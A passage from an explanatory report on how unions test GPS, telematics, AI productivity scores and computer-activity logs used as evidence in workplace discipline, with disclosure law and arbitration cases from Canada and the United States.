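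Even without such a clause, the employer must prove the misconduct. Canadian National gave a worker 59 demerit points for attending an anti-mask rally. Added to his earlier record, the points were enough to dismiss him. The company's only evidence was a screenshot from a video. The worker had not admitted attending, and the union pointed out that the company had not questioned other employees who were there. The arbitrator held that the screenshot did not prove the charge, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Firing of worker for attending anti-mask rally based on flimsy evidence*.

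## What the employer must disclose about the machine

Once an arbitrator admits a machine record, the union has to show that it is wrong, incomplete or misread. Workers can often contradict a supervisor from memory, but few can contradict a log that way. The employer, or a software company it pays, holds nearly everything that would reveal a fault, so the union's chance of reducing the record's weight depends heavily on what it can obtain before the hearing.

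### What a union needs to test the record

In the earlier example of the delivery van that stood still for 47 minutes, the manager will probably bring a one-page report with that figure on it. The union needs the underlying readings in the file the system exports, not a printout. With one reading every thirty seconds, the file should contain about 94. If it contains 20, the software filled in the rest, and the van may have moved between readings.

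The union also needs the settings in force when the software flagged the employee, because an administrator may since have changed the threshold for idle time. It needs the software version too, because vendors update their products remotely. If a vendor has replaced the model that flagged a driver in March, it may be impossible to rerun that model in October. A union that expects a dispute should ask the employer at once to preserve the version number and the original output.

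Repair tickets and error logs show whether the unit had previously lost its signal or reset its clock. For an AI alert, the most useful error record may be a count of the alerts that human reviewers looked at and rejected, which shows whether false alarms outnumber real violations at that workplace.

An access log lists who opened, edited or exported a file, and when. It might show that a manager exported only twenty minutes of a shift, or started searching one worker's records the day after that worker filed a grievance.

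Records for other workers show whether the employer punished anyone else for the same conduct, which matters under both *Wm. Scott* and Daugherty's tests. They can also expose a fault in the machine. If every van that visits one loading dock seems to stop there for half an hour, the dock's steel roof is more likely to explain the readings than the drivers' conduct.

Someone must also explain the system under cross-examination. A supervisor who reads a figure off a dashboard can testify only to what the dashboard displayed. The employer's administrator can usually explain the settings, but often only the vendor's engineers know how the software computes a result, and the vendor is not a party to the case.

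Few unions need all of this for a written warning. An expert can cost more than the pay at stake, and if the driver admits the stop and disputes only the reason for it, the error logs won't help him.

### Production orders in Canada

Canadian arbitrators can order disclosure themselves. Ontario's labor statute, for example, lets an arbitrator require a party to produce documents that may be relevant, before or during the hearing. The union has to show that a document is arguably relevant, meaning that it could bear on an issue in the case, but not that it will help. In a widely cited 1993 ruling involving West Park Hospital, the arbitrator added that the request must be specific and clearly connected to the positions the parties are taking, and that disclosure must not cause undue prejudice. The request also must not be a "fishing expedition," a search for a case that the union does not yet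 have.

In 2025, arbitrator Randall Noonan applied these ideas to a dismissal in British Columbia. A health authority had dismissed an employee for bullying, harassment and discrimination after an outside investigator wrote two reports against him. The same complainant had also accused three co-workers, whom the employer disciplined but did not dismiss. According to Aird & Berlis' *Arbitration Decisions Shed Light on WSIB Bar and Document Disclosure*, the nurses' union wanted the complete investigation files, the three co-workers' discipline records, and any internal correspondence about the man's age or retirement plans.

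Noonan ordered the employer to produce the investigation files, including internal correspondence about the discipline. The employer had relied on the reports, so the union was entitled to test their reliability. He also ordered it to produce the co-workers' records, because consistency is part of the *Wm. Scott* framework. He refused to order production of the correspondence about age and retirement, since the union had no evidence that age had played a part. The law firm, which advises employers, warned that the order's breadth might surprise them, because they tend to treat internal messages as private deliberation.

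The reasoning applies fairly well to machine-generated evidence, although the case did not involve software. An outside investigator's report and a vendor's score are both conclusions that an employer pays for and then acts on. If a union may read the draft witness statements behind the report, it has a good argument for seeing the readings and settings behind the score.

Arbitrators' refusal to order disclosure on suspicion alone also applies to machine evidence, where it is harder on unions. Someone who suspects a human investigator of bias may be able to point to a remark or a past quarrel, but evidence that software misjudges one loading dock or one kind of uniform is usually in the data the union is asking for. The union does better to start with something from outside the system that contradicts its record, such as a fuel receipt, the driver's phone location or another worker's complaint,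 and then ask for the logs that would resolve the contradiction.

A production order covers only what the employer holds or has a right to obtain. The arbitrator can summon the vendor as a witness, but a Canadian summons has little force against a company in California. The contract between employer and vendor may therefore determine what the arbitrator and the parties can see.

### The duty to supply information in the United States

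An American union can ask for the same material before an arbitrator is appointed. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith, and in *Acme Industrial* (1967) the Supreme Court confirmed that this duty includes giving the union the information it needs to decide whether a grievance is worth pursuing. The union has to meet only a low threshold, close to the one courts use for pretrial discovery.

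Information about the workers a union represents is presumptively relevant. The union has to explain why anything else is relevant, but it can succeed. For example, according to the opinion on FindLaw, a federal appeals court enforced an order against the telephone company CenturyTel of Montana for withholding information about non-union technicians working in the union's jurisdiction. If an employer refuses a request, the union can file an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The National Labor Relations Act does not cover government employers, but many states impose a similar duty to disclose on them.

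A dispute over a silent video at a Miami casino shows how far the duty to disclose reaches and how slowly it is enforced. In September 2023 a housekeeping manager gave two housekeepers a documented verbal coaching for their conduct at a staff meeting. One of the housekeepers, accused of shoving a laundry cart and throwing a container, wrote on the form that she was showing how a colleague had behaved. Human resources managers later watched the surveillance footage, and one described it to the union.

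The union asked to see the video. The casino refused, saying that the manager had relied on what he saw himself and that the video had no sound. It also said the union would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, but did not send one until February 2024, two months after the union had filed a charge.

In the NLRB's *Gretna Racing, LLC, d/b/a Magic City Casino* (2026), all three members agreed that the casino had broken the law. The union was entitled to see the video it had requested, even though the casino said nobody had based the discipline on it. The Board found that the casino had raised confidentiality too late. The casino also argued that the request no longer mattered because the discipline had lapsed under the collective agreement, but the grievance was still pending at the hearing. The order came more than two and a half years after the union first asked for the video.

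The Board ordered the casino to let the union watch the video. Member Prouty noted that when an employer refuses a request like the union's first one, the standard remedy is to make it provide a copy. Watching the video is enough to decide whether a woman threw a container, but an expert needs the file to determine whether a recording has a gap or its clock was wrong.

The duty can also cover the rules an employer uses to judge its workers. In February 2026 the Board held that Qwest, another telephone company, should have turned over information from a management handbook on evaluating technicians, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lumen Subsidiary Wins Mixed NLRB Ruling on Information Requests* (2026). The thresholds in a scoring program serve the same purpose as such a handbook, so a union can reasonably argue that the same rule applies. Qwest defeated a different request by showing that the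 information did not exist, as Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2026) reports. Many monitoring systems delete raw data after a few weeks, so a union that asks late may be told that the data no longer exists.

Once a case reaches arbitration, the union can also ask the arbitrator for a subpoena, including one to the vendor, which has no duty to give the union information. The Federal Arbitration Act lets arbitrators order people to appear and bring documents, and courts can enforce those orders. Courts disagree about whether an outsider must hand over documents before the hearing, so the union's lawyer may not see the vendor's records until the vendor's witness appears at the hearing.

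### The New York Times Tech Guild dispute

In a pending dispute at The New York Times, the Tech Guild, which represents around 700 tech workers at the company, is seeking information about AI tools that it says track staff. Its parent union, the NewsGuild of New York, filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge in May 2026. The union's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) alleges that management used AI programs to monitor members' performance in breach of their contract, failed to notify the union, and did not respond to requests for information sent on March 26, April 22 and May 6.

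The grievances concern DX, which measures software developers' output, efficiency and use of generative AI, and Glean, a search tool that indexes internal documents and emails, according to the Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *The AI Fight Brewing Inside the New York Times*. Ben Harnett, an engineer who chairs the unit's committee on generative AI, told The Verge that the company introduced DX to measure itself as a whole and then began applying benchmarks to individuals. In a longer excerpt, in beSpacific's *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*, he says that managers in disciplinary situations now tell workers, for example, that they made one pull request (a proposed change to shared code) per week, 25 percent below the industry standard.

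If those numbers are right, the standard is one and a third pull requests a week. An engineer could meet it with one extra request every three weeks, or by splitting some larger changes in two. To challenge the comparison, the union would need to know whose work makes up the "industry standard", whether DX counts time spent reviewing other people's code, and how the rest of the team scored. Harnett gave the example loosely and speaks for one side, so it does not show how often managers cite such figures.

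A New York Times spokesperson told Fox News (*New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*) that the company disagrees with the characterizations in the grievance and will respond through its normal contractual process. The spokesperson said the Times would answer the information request "in due course," as it had with more than 80 others from the Guild in recent years. The company did not answer The Verge's specific questions about how it uses DX and Glean.

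The Times can fairly argue that answering a request this broad takes time, since the union asked about past, current, planned and contemplated uses of AI. A long delay would be harder to justify for the benchmarks that managers allegedly quote in disciplinary meetings. The Roosevelt Institute, a policy research group, points out that US labor law does not clearly require employers to bargain over management by algorithm. That uncertainty matters less to the Tech Guild's grievances, because a union can request information to enforce a contract it already has.

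The NLRB's docket entry, *The New York Times Company* (2026), listed the charge as open in June 2026, and no ruling on the charge or award on the grievances appears to be public. A quick result would be unusual. An earlier charge against the company for withholding information, the NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2024), was still open in March 2026, some 17 months after the union filed it. In September, the Times Guild, a separate unit of editorial, advertising and support staff, was still fighting for AI protections in its own contract (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

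### When the vendor claims a trade secret

Employers sometimes respond to a request for settings or code by saying that these belong to the vendor and that their contract forbids disclosure. There can be legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a scoring method, and drivers who learn that the software ignores stops under five minutes may start taking four-minute stops. But much of what a union needs is not the vendor's secret, such as one driver's position readings, the date of a repair, or a threshold that the employer picked from a menu.

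Source code is seldom worth fighting over, because a modern AI model's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and an arbitrator would learn very little from reading the program around them. Running the same version on fifty clips whose contents everyone can see would be more informative.

The leading US case on secrecy concerned paper aptitude tests that Detroit Edison used to fill some skilled jobs. No applicant from the union's ranks scored high enough, and the union filed a grievance and asked for the questions and answer sheets. The company feared that the questions would leak and spoil the test. An administrative law judge proposed giving the material to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union, but the NLRB ordered the company to give it to the union directly. In 1979 the Supreme Court set that order aside because it did not adequately protect the company's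 interest in secrecy.

Expert inspection and a confidentiality order are still two of the usual answers. The confidentiality terms matter. The agreement the casino eventually sent let it decide in good faith which footage was confidential. It allowed only one named organizer and outside lawyers and experts to see the video, and it made the losing side pay the legal costs of any enforcement lawsuit. The union refused to sign, partly because its shop stewards, who also investigate grievances, would not have been allowed to see the video. An arbitrator who writes the order can leave such terms out.

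The parties can also choose a neutral person to examine the data on their behalf. A 1989 settlement at The Washington Post, reproduced in administrative law judge Rosas's 2026 decision in *WP Company LLC, d/b/a The Washington Post*, gave the union pay data without names. A neutral selected by both sides could compare it with the named records at the Post's offices, but could not copy anything. This arrangement can confirm that a summary matches the underlying data, but it is less good at finding mistakes that only a co-worker would recognize. The settlement also had no end date, and the Post was still relying on it in 2022 to refuse the union named salary data. A union that accepts such terms for one grievance should include an end date.

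If the employer still withholds the material, the arbitrator may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. Arbitrators are cautious about this and generally expect that the party controlled the evidence and had no good explanation for its absence. An employer can often say truthfully that it never had the vendor's code. The inference also suits a missing video better than a hidden formula, because an arbitrator can suppose that a deleted clip showed the worker doing nothing wrong, but it is hard to guess what an unseen formula would have revealed.

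Excluding the score, or admitting it and giving it no weight, is often a simpler solution. The employer has the burden of proof, so the arbitrator can find that a score nobody can test does not prove misconduct, without finding that the score was wrong. The vendor keeps its secret, and the employer can still try to prove the case with witnesses and raw logs. Legislators have sometimes favored the vendor more. California's new rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027, give workers access to an explanation but let employers withhold the system's logic as a trade secret, according to the Roosevelt Institute.

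### The Houston teachers' scores

The closest decided example of a secret score used in dismissals is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court case rather than an arbitration award. Texas does not let school districts make collective agreements with teachers, so the union had no just-cause clause to enforce. Instead, the union and several teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids government bodies to deprive people of property, including some rights to a job, without due process of law.

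The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's students had improved on standardized tests compared with average growth across the state, and sorted teachers into five levels. The district used low ratings as a ground for ending teachers' employment. SAS kept its calculations secret even from the district, which conceded that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so.

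The teachers could see their ratings but could not recompute them. Their expert, who had only limited access to the software during the lawsuit, concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to verify the results. Mistakes were also hard to correct because the scores depended on one another, so changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district told teachers that this would be costly and could change everyone else's rating.

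In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the due process claim could go to trial. Earlier cases required the district to give a teacher its reasons in enough detail to show any error. Smith observed that a data-entry or coding error could produce a wrong score, and that a teacher who could not reproduce the score could not detect the error. He did not order SAS to disclose its method. When a public agency's use of a secret algorithm for employment decisions violates due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact."

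The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too poor a measure to use at all. Smith thought the district could rationally rely on a rough measure. He did not find that any particular score was wrong, and without a trial he made no final finding that the district had violated anyone's rights. The district had let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016. It settled in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that remained unverified, and paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs.

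A union could cite the ruling in arbitration as persuasive reasoning, although constitutional due process rules do not bind private employers. It would argue that an employer cannot prove misconduct or poor performance with a number that neither side can check. An employer would reply that EVAAS was an extreme case, since each score depended on the data of thousands of other people, while a driver who disputes a GPS trail needs only a map and the readings for one van.

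## GPS and vehicle tracking data

A union that has the map and the readings still needs to know where mistakes are likely. Satellites contribute only to the first of several steps that lead to an accusation such as "you were at home for 38 minutes". The other steps depend on software, settings and a manager's assumptions.

### How a position becomes an accusation

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about a foot in a billionth of a second, so tiny timing errors put the position off by several feet. The US government's GPS website says a smartphone under open sky is typically accurate to within 16 feet (4.9 meters), though individual readings can be further off, and that accuracy is worse near buildings, bridges and trees. Among tall buildings, a signal may bounce off a wall before reaching the receiver, which can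 put the recorded position on the wrong side of the street.

A tracking device stores readings at intervals, so its data can't establish for certain what happened in between. If a truck reports every ten minutes, a short trip between reports may not appear in the data. Timestamps can also be wrong. Many systems store Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of Toronto in summer and five in winter, so software that ignores the clock change will shift a noon lunch stop by an hour for part of the year. A gap in the readings may mean that the device lost the satellites, the cellular network or its power. A device that loses only the network can often save its readings and send them later.

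Software then matches each reading to a road or an address, usually the nearest one on its map. It may place a van behind a row of shops at a house on the next street. A speeding report can also be wrong even when the speed is right, because the software may use the limit for the wrong road. Suppose a truck is doing 90 kilometers an hour on a highway with a limit of 100. If the software matches it to the service road alongside, where the limit is 60, it will record the driver as 30 over the limit.

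An employer then uses a rule to convert the readings into events. For example, it may draw a zone around an address and count any reading inside it as a visit. A circle with a radius of 300 feet covers about six and a half acres, which in a city can include dozens of other buildings. If a vehicle stops near the edge of the zone, ordinary variation in the readings can cause one long stop to be recorded as several visits.

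Automated rules for interpreting movement also produce false reports. In 2020 the National Association of Postal Supervisors, whose members manage letter carriers, complained to the Postal Service about reports of vehicles driving in reverse. Scanners report each carrier's position once a minute. If a carrier forgets a parcel, turns the truck around and gets back to the last address within that minute, the system can report that the truck reversed there. The supervisors said driving down the middle of a one-lane road could produce the same false report.

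The final report totals the events, often for one employee over a period a manager has chosen. The manager then infers that the employee was with the vehicle, had no work reason to be there and knew it was wrong. In the few published awards with enough detail to compare, unions mostly lost when they challenged the accuracy of GPS in general terms, and did better when they challenged the manager's inferences about the employee.

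### Dwayne Selden's 168 hours

In *Opinion & Award*, Arbitrator Pecklers (2025) ruled on the dismissal of Dwayne Selden, who supervised sewer crews for the Philadelphia Water Department. Selden had more than twenty years' service and had never been disciplined. Someone complained anonymously that a department vehicle was regularly parked near Lonnie's D & M, an auto repair shop. Candi Jones, a human resources official, traced the vehicle to Selden, learned online that he was one of the shop's owners, and found no record that he had permission for a second job. She then pulled the vehicle's GPS data.

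According to the department's dismissal notice, the vehicle was at the shop for 168 hours, 7 minutes and 56 seconds of Selden's workdays. The public copy of the award omits the dates, but the city described about ten months of visits, or roughly 200 working days. If the total covers the same months, it averages about 50 minutes a day. The union said Selden was entitled to a half-hour lunch and two 15-minute breaks, an hour in all. If so, he could have accumulated a similar total by spending every break at his own shop.

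The details of the visits were harder to explain. The city said that some lasted nearly two hours and that they happened at all times of day. Selden also had to fill in "move sheets" listing where he went, and the city compared these with the GPS data. It said that in one month the vehicle was on the shop's block at times when his sheets listed nine other locations around North Philadelphia. The union replied that supervisors estimated their entries, that nobody had ever collected the sheets, and that a colleague filled his in the same way. Estimating could explain wrong times, but it does not as easily explain repeatedly listing the wrong neighborhood.

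The department sent its findings to the city's Inspector General, whose investigators watched the shop. They handed Selden a letter calling him to an interview while he was at the shop with his city vehicle. The investigators reported that at the interview he admitted driving to the shop daily to check on his mechanics and said he usually stayed about fifteen minutes. When they showed him GPS logs with longer stays, he questioned the data. Nobody recorded the interview, and at the hearing Selden denied making the admission. Pecklers believed the Inspector General's deputy, partly because a career investigator has an interest in being truthful.

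A large part of the union's case was that the GPS data was unreliable. Selden said that when a city vehicle got stuck in mud at the Navy Yard, his boss told him the system could not distinguish it from other vehicles nearby. The boss did not corroborate this, and Pecklers noted that there was no evidence of other city vehicles near the shop anyway. John Deleo, a deputy commissioner in the fleet department, testified that the system could locate a vehicle to within 15 to 20 feet. The union also pointed out that weather affects accuracy, and that the data once showed Selden's vehicle idling for over 20 minutes in a motor vehicle office's parking lot, where he said he had never sat with the engine running.

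Pecklers found no support in the record for the claim that the data was unreliable. The city had counted 353 visits to the area around the shop, so isolated errors, even if proved, would not matter to him. He also rejected Selden's explanation that he sometimes parked at the shop and walked to a sewer site because he could not find a space. The work often required heavy equipment, and Pecklers thought a man carrying it would sooner block traffic than walk two or three blocks. He denied the grievance on July 2, 2025.

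The evidence for the system's accuracy was thin. Deleo's figure is about right for open sky but probably optimistic for a city street, and he spoke for the department that runs the system. No outside expert tested it. But for the vehicle to have been at a work site rather than the shop, as the union needed, the GPS would have had to be off by at least a block hundreds of times. The investigators had also, in effect, tested the system. The city told Pecklers that they had used the GPS data to predict where Selden would be, and they found him there.

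### Drivers who blame the equipment

GPS data met less scrutiny at Clark Reefer Lines, a trucking company in British Columbia. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *GPS data 'very reliable' despite union assertion*, the company dismissed driver Robert Harbermehl in February 2015, two months after he started, for poor ratings and speeding. He responded to the speeding allegation with photographs of snow-covered speed-limit signs. At the hearing, the company relied on GPS records from a different day, which showed him driving up to 26 kilometers an hour over the limit. The union replied that his speedometer was faulty and that the GPS data contradicted his log book.

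Arbitrator Michael Fleming accepted the data in August 2018 because the trucking industry widely uses GPS and generally regards it as "very reliable" for managing fleets. That is a reason to trust GPS in general, but it doesn't settle whether the software had the right limit for that road or whether that truck's unit was working. However, Harbermehl's two defenses were in tension, because he would not have needed a faulty speedometer as an excuse for speeding if the GPS speed was wrong. Drivers also write their own log books, so a conflict between the log book and the GPS data does not by itself count against the GPS.

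The award is a weak precedent for ordinary dismissals because Harbermehl was on probation. Fleming only had to decide whether the company had acted arbitrarily, in a discriminatory way or in bad faith, so he did not need to find the speeding proved to the just-cause standard.

A 2025 Alberta award under just cause also went against a driver who blamed the system. Drivers for Martin-Brower, which delivers to McDonald's restaurants, log their hours in Samsara, a telematics system that also tracks the trucks. Aird & Berlis' *Time Theft at the Tailgate* describes the shift of July 26, 2023 that led to the driver's dismissal. He asked for pay for a missed 45-minute lunch, but video from a restaurant and a 7-Eleven showed that he had taken a 26-minute break. He also logged out of Samsara more than an hour after leaving the company's property and claimed pay for that time. Two days after the shift,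 he certified the log as accurate, and the company dismissed him the same day.

The employee said a glitch in Samsara had caused the late logout, that he had felt unwell, and that he had not checked the log before certifying it. The union argued that he should have had a chance to explain before the company dismissed him. Arbitrator Cheryl Yingst Bartel upheld the dismissal despite his clean three-year record. She held that he was responsible for checking his log, and that failing to check it did not excuse claiming pay for time he had not worked.

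The lunch claim was false whatever Samsara recorded, because cameras separate from Samsara had filmed the break. The logout is less certain, since software can fail to register a tap on a screen, and the law firm's account mentions no error log or evidence from the vendor. If the late logout had been the only charge, the union would have had good reason to ask for those records and for the logs of other drivers who finished that evening. But the arbitrator could confirm that the lunch claim was false, which made the claim of a glitch much harder to believe.

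### The disconnected unit and the parked truck

A tracker can also stop transmitting, and an employer may suspect that the worker switched it off. At First Student, a bus company in Alberta, a worker named Marusiak drove a service van from one yard to another to maintain buses. Canadian Labour Reporter (2020) reports that GPS data showed him going home for 38 minutes during a shift in November 2018, and seven more times over the next three weeks for 36 to 53 minutes each time, a total of between five and seven hours. On December 5, the van's unit stopped transmitting at the second yard and sent no data for nearly seven hours.

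The company dismissed him. He said he had gone home to check on his wife, who was recovering from surgery, and had not wanted to bother a manager who seemed annoyed by earlier requests for time off. He denied touching the unit. He said the van stood unlocked in the yard and other workers sometimes went into it for washer fluid or antifreeze.

Arbitrator Roger Gunn found no proof that Marusiak had disconnected the unit, since other people had access to it. Disabling a tracker is a more serious charge than going home because it suggests planning and concealment. To prove it, the company would have needed a witness, camera footage or some record of who was in the van. A gap in the tracking data just before a trip home would have been suspicious, but the van was at a yard where he was supposed to be.

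The remaining charges held up because the GPS data contradicted Marusiak's timesheets. Gunn found that he had falsified at least five timesheets and used the van without permission. He still reinstated him without back pay, citing his 16 years of service, his wife's illness, and the company's ability to check his future timesheets against GPS data. Selden's vehicle also had a tracker, but Philadelphia argued that it could not trust him to work unsupervised. Unlike Marusiak, who explained his trips home, Selden denied wrongdoing at the hearing, and his visits had gone on for months.

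The inference from GPS data failed more plainly in a case at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, which arbitrator Ronald Hoh decided in January 2019. The grievor had worked there for 17 years with no discipline, most recently driving alone to customers' homes in Sacramento to deal with gas leaks, shutoffs and similar jobs. On a laptop in her truck she marked each job "en route," "on site" and "complete." The truck reported its position every ten minutes or every mile, whichever came first.

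A supervisor noticed that on December 26, 2016 she had been "en route" to one job for two hours and forty minutes. PG&E compared her entries with the GPS data for that day and others and, by its count, found about 22 false entries in four days. The data also placed her truck at a CVS pharmacy for 28 minutes, at a Target store for 42 and at a gas station with a liquor store for about six. PG&E concluded that she had been running personal errands, and dismissed her for that and for falsifying records, spending time at home and avoiding work.

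Hoh would not assume that she had run errands. He thought it "equally possible" that she had parked at the stores to update her records, which company policy allowed. The company's data could not show whether she went inside. A receipt or store video might have shown this, and Martin-Brower had found that kind of evidence at the 7-Eleven. The six-minute stop raises another doubt, which Hoh did not discuss. A truck that reports its position every ten minutes or every mile can make a six-minute stop between two reports, so that figure must have come from some other signal or from an estimate.

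The GPS data accurately showed how long a PG&E employee spent at home, but the charge against her failed in part. She lived on her route and usually waited at home between jobs, and a steward testified that other workers did the same. PG&E had a rule against this, but supervisors had only read it aloud at a noisy meeting, without posting it or handing out copies. Arbitrator Hoh held that this was not enough notice for a rule that could lead to dismissal.

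For the false entries, Hoh required proof of intent. He asked whether she had gained money or avoided work, whether the discrepancies were too improbable to be mistakes, and whether she had repeated them. Most of the entries, such as marking a job complete after she had driven away, had gained her nothing, but four convinced him of intent. On December 26, for example, she marked herself "en route" to a job at 10:45 a.m., never went there, arrived home at 11:14 and stayed until 1:25 p.m.

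Hoh replaced the dismissal with a 90-day unpaid suspension and ordered back pay for the rest of the nearly two years she had been out. He relied on her record, the charges PG&E had failed to prove, and an earlier case at the company. In that case, a worker in Chico had claimed 49 hours over six days but spent only about nine of those hours completing jobs and more than 17 at home. PG&E had given him one day off with pay to think about his future.

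### Stationary time at the Postal Service

The store stops at PG&E were hard to interpret because a parked truck's location reveals little about what its driver is doing. The US Postal Service has the same problem every day, on a much larger scale, when letter carriers stand still.

The Postal Service has reason to want location data. An early report by its Office of Inspector General found that a small percentage of carriers committed misconduct on their routes, including theft of time. Managers often missed it because carriers usually work unsupervised and managers made poor use of street observations and operational reports. In September 2011 the office found GPS on only 3 percent of delivery vehicles (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2011). Managers who had GPS said it had curbed bad behavior, but their evidence was anecdotal.

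Letter carriers now use a handheld scanner, the Mobile Delivery Device, which records its position over time and logs a "stationary event" when it appears not to be moving. The National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC) reports in its magazine, The Postal Record (2023), that managers in some places have disciplined carriers over the number or total length of these events. They usually charge the carrier with failing to work conscientiously and effectively.

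The union responds that a carrier may have a legitimate reason for not moving, such as filling a bank of mailboxes for an apartment building, collecting parcels, fueling the truck, loading more mail, eating lunch or cooling down in the heat. A scanner left in the truck while the carrier walks a block of houses will also log a long stop, even though the carrier is busy delivering mail.

The union also lists causes of bad data, including walls, vehicle roofs, tall buildings, mountains, extreme weather, faulty maps, poor cellular service and a dying battery. Some are more useful as defenses than others. Poor cellular service mainly delays or interrupts the sending of data, so it explains missing readings better than wrong ones. A building or a vehicle roof can weaken the satellite signal. A steward who wants an arbitrator to doubt a recorded stop should say which fault could have produced that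 record.

Suppose a manager accuses a mail carrier of being stationary for 70 minutes in a day. She is entitled to a 30-minute lunch and two 10-minute breaks, which may account for 50 of those minutes, and she spent another 12 filling group mailboxes. A parcel pickup or a talk with a customer could explain the remaining 8 minutes, which are less than 2 percent of an eight-hour day.

The subtraction works only if the timestamps support it. If the 70 minutes include all of her lunch and both breaks, 8 minutes are unexplained. If she ate lunch while walking to the bank, and the log shows her moving for those 30 minutes, only 20 of the stationary minutes were breaks and 38 are unexplained. A total can mislead in either direction, so both sides need the list of events with times and places. Eight unexplained minutes on one day are insignificant, but eight minutes outside the same coffee shop every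 morning for a month would at least justify asking her about them.

Read together, the Postal Service's handbooks support treating a stationary event as a reason for a manager to check in person. One tells carriers to expect supervision at all times. Another, Handbook M-39, tells managers to supervise carriers on the street openly and "not to spy or use other covert techniques." It also allows a manager with substantial evidence of loitering to accompany the carrier, or meet the carrier on the route, to find out the cause. The union goes further and says that managers should document any alleged time-wasting by observing it on the street, much as UPS must do for most offenses under its contract.

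The Postal Service could fairly reply that a scanner the carrier holds all day is not covert, and that the handbook does not forbid managers to read the scanner's records. But a carrier can know about the scanner without knowing that a manager will add up the pauses it records and bring charges. The Zellstoff Celgar mill could not rely on its swipe-card data for a similar reason, although that case was decided under a privacy statute.

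In 2025 the NALC extended its argument to Geotab, a telematics system that reports on seat belt use in postal vehicles. It said managers should not discipline carriers on Geotab reports alone, and compared the practice to discipline over stationary events. New York City managers had already begun disciplining city workers over Geotab data in 2018, according to *PEP Talk*, part of the union publication Public Employee Press. The data is stronger evidence of misconduct for seat belts than for stationary events, because an unfastened belt in a moving truck has few innocent explanations and the remaining doubt is whether the sensor worked.

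The Postal Record article cites no arbitration award on stationary time, so it gives the union's position rather than a settled rule. In the postal system, regional arbitrators hear ordinary discipline cases and use six questions, similar to Daugherty's, from a joint manual of the union and the Postal Service. One question is whether management investigated thoroughly before it acted. A manager who read a stationary report and never asked the carrier about it would have difficulty showing that.

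### Patterns, second records and explanations

A long pattern helps an employer because random errors rarely repeat in the same way. A stray reading might place a van at its driver's house once, but stray readings are very unlikely to do so eight times in three weeks. Repetition does not rule out a systematic error, however. A badly drawn zone will produce a false visit every day that the driver's route passes it, so a year of such visits is no better evidence than one. An employer needs evidence from outside the tracking system to distinguish real visits from false ones.

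Investigators can test a GPS log by checking a random sample of its recorded visits. Suppose they check ten and find the vehicle where the log put it every time. A log that was right only 74 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of matching all ten. With thirty visits, a log that was right 90 percent of the time would have about a 4 percent chance of matching them all. A few days of observation can therefore support months of data. The sample has to be random, because investigators who choose the days when a visit looked most likely learn much less about the other days.

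GPS data can be checked against another machine's records. In a British Columbia case summarized by MacLean (2013), the City of Surrey dismissed a long-serving by-law officer for time theft. The city could compare GPS data from his vehicle with times recorded by an electronic fob he carried. Arbitrator Mark Brown upheld the dismissal in October 2012. The officer had many commendations, but he had also been disciplined for time theft and dishonesty in 2004 or earlier.

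An employer's case also grows stronger when the worker gives an explanation that can be tested. Norton Rose Fulbright describes an Ontario employer that sent workers to job sites in separate vehicles during the pandemic. After a complaint that one man was not turning up, the employer used GPS data to show he had been away from his assigned sites for more than 200 paid hours. He said he had too little work to fill the day and had spent the time in parking lots or at home, answering emails, reading company policies and doing online training. The employer produced schedules showing he had work to do, and computer logs showing he rarely sent work emails or opened the policies. The arbitrator upheld the dismissal.

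The same procedure protects a worker who is telling the truth. If the logs had been full of emails, the GPS data would still have been accurate, but the case for time theft would have been far weaker. An employer that never asks for an explanation misses the chance to learn this.

An employee's explanation is most useful soon after the event. *Monitoring Employee Whereabouts* (Lavitt, 2011), a conference paper by a union-side lawyer, describes how the oil company BP put recorders in its vehicles in Alaska, where two security officers had previously enforced the driving rules by watching and using radar. In 2005 the office of the National Labor Relations Board's General Counsel noted that the recorders left workers worse off, partly because they could no longer explain themselves immediately after the apparent offense. A driver stopped by an officer can point to a moose on the road, but if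 he is questioned three weeks later, he may not remember which day it was.

Hoh allowed for fading memory in the PG&E case, but he seems to have got the dates wrong. He excused the grievor's vague answers at a grievance meeting, saying it took place more than a year after her dismissal. She was dismissed on January 31, 2017, and elsewhere his award dates the meeting to February 3 or March 1 of that year. Supervisors had asked her about the December 26 gap three days after it happened, and she could not explain it then either. His point about memory was sound for the November shift, which nobody asked her about until weeks later, but weak for the December one.

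Location data sometimes clears the worker. Lavitt also reports a 1999 ruling on the duty to bargain at a New Jersey hospital where nurses wore badges that tracked them around the ward. The hospital had used the data twice, and both times it cleared the nurses. The system kept records for only seven to ten days, so a nurse accused later could not have relied on them unless someone had already downloaded them.

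## Keystroke, login and computer activity records

An office worker's computer logs can contain a minute-by-minute account of what happened on one device but nothing about what the worker did away from it. A vehicle tracker, by contrast, records where a van is but not what its driver is doing.

### What each log captures

A keystroke counter counts key presses and reports the totals, usually by the hour. Unlike a keylogger, it does not record what the person typed. Five hundred keystrokes in an hour is roughly 100 English words, or two to three minutes of typing. An hour spent reading a contract, talking to a client on the phone or working out a problem on paper produces a count of zero.

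Mouse movement fills some of these gaps, because people scroll while they read, but it is easy to fake. A "jiggler", a cheap device that moves the pointer, makes a computer appear active when nobody is using it.

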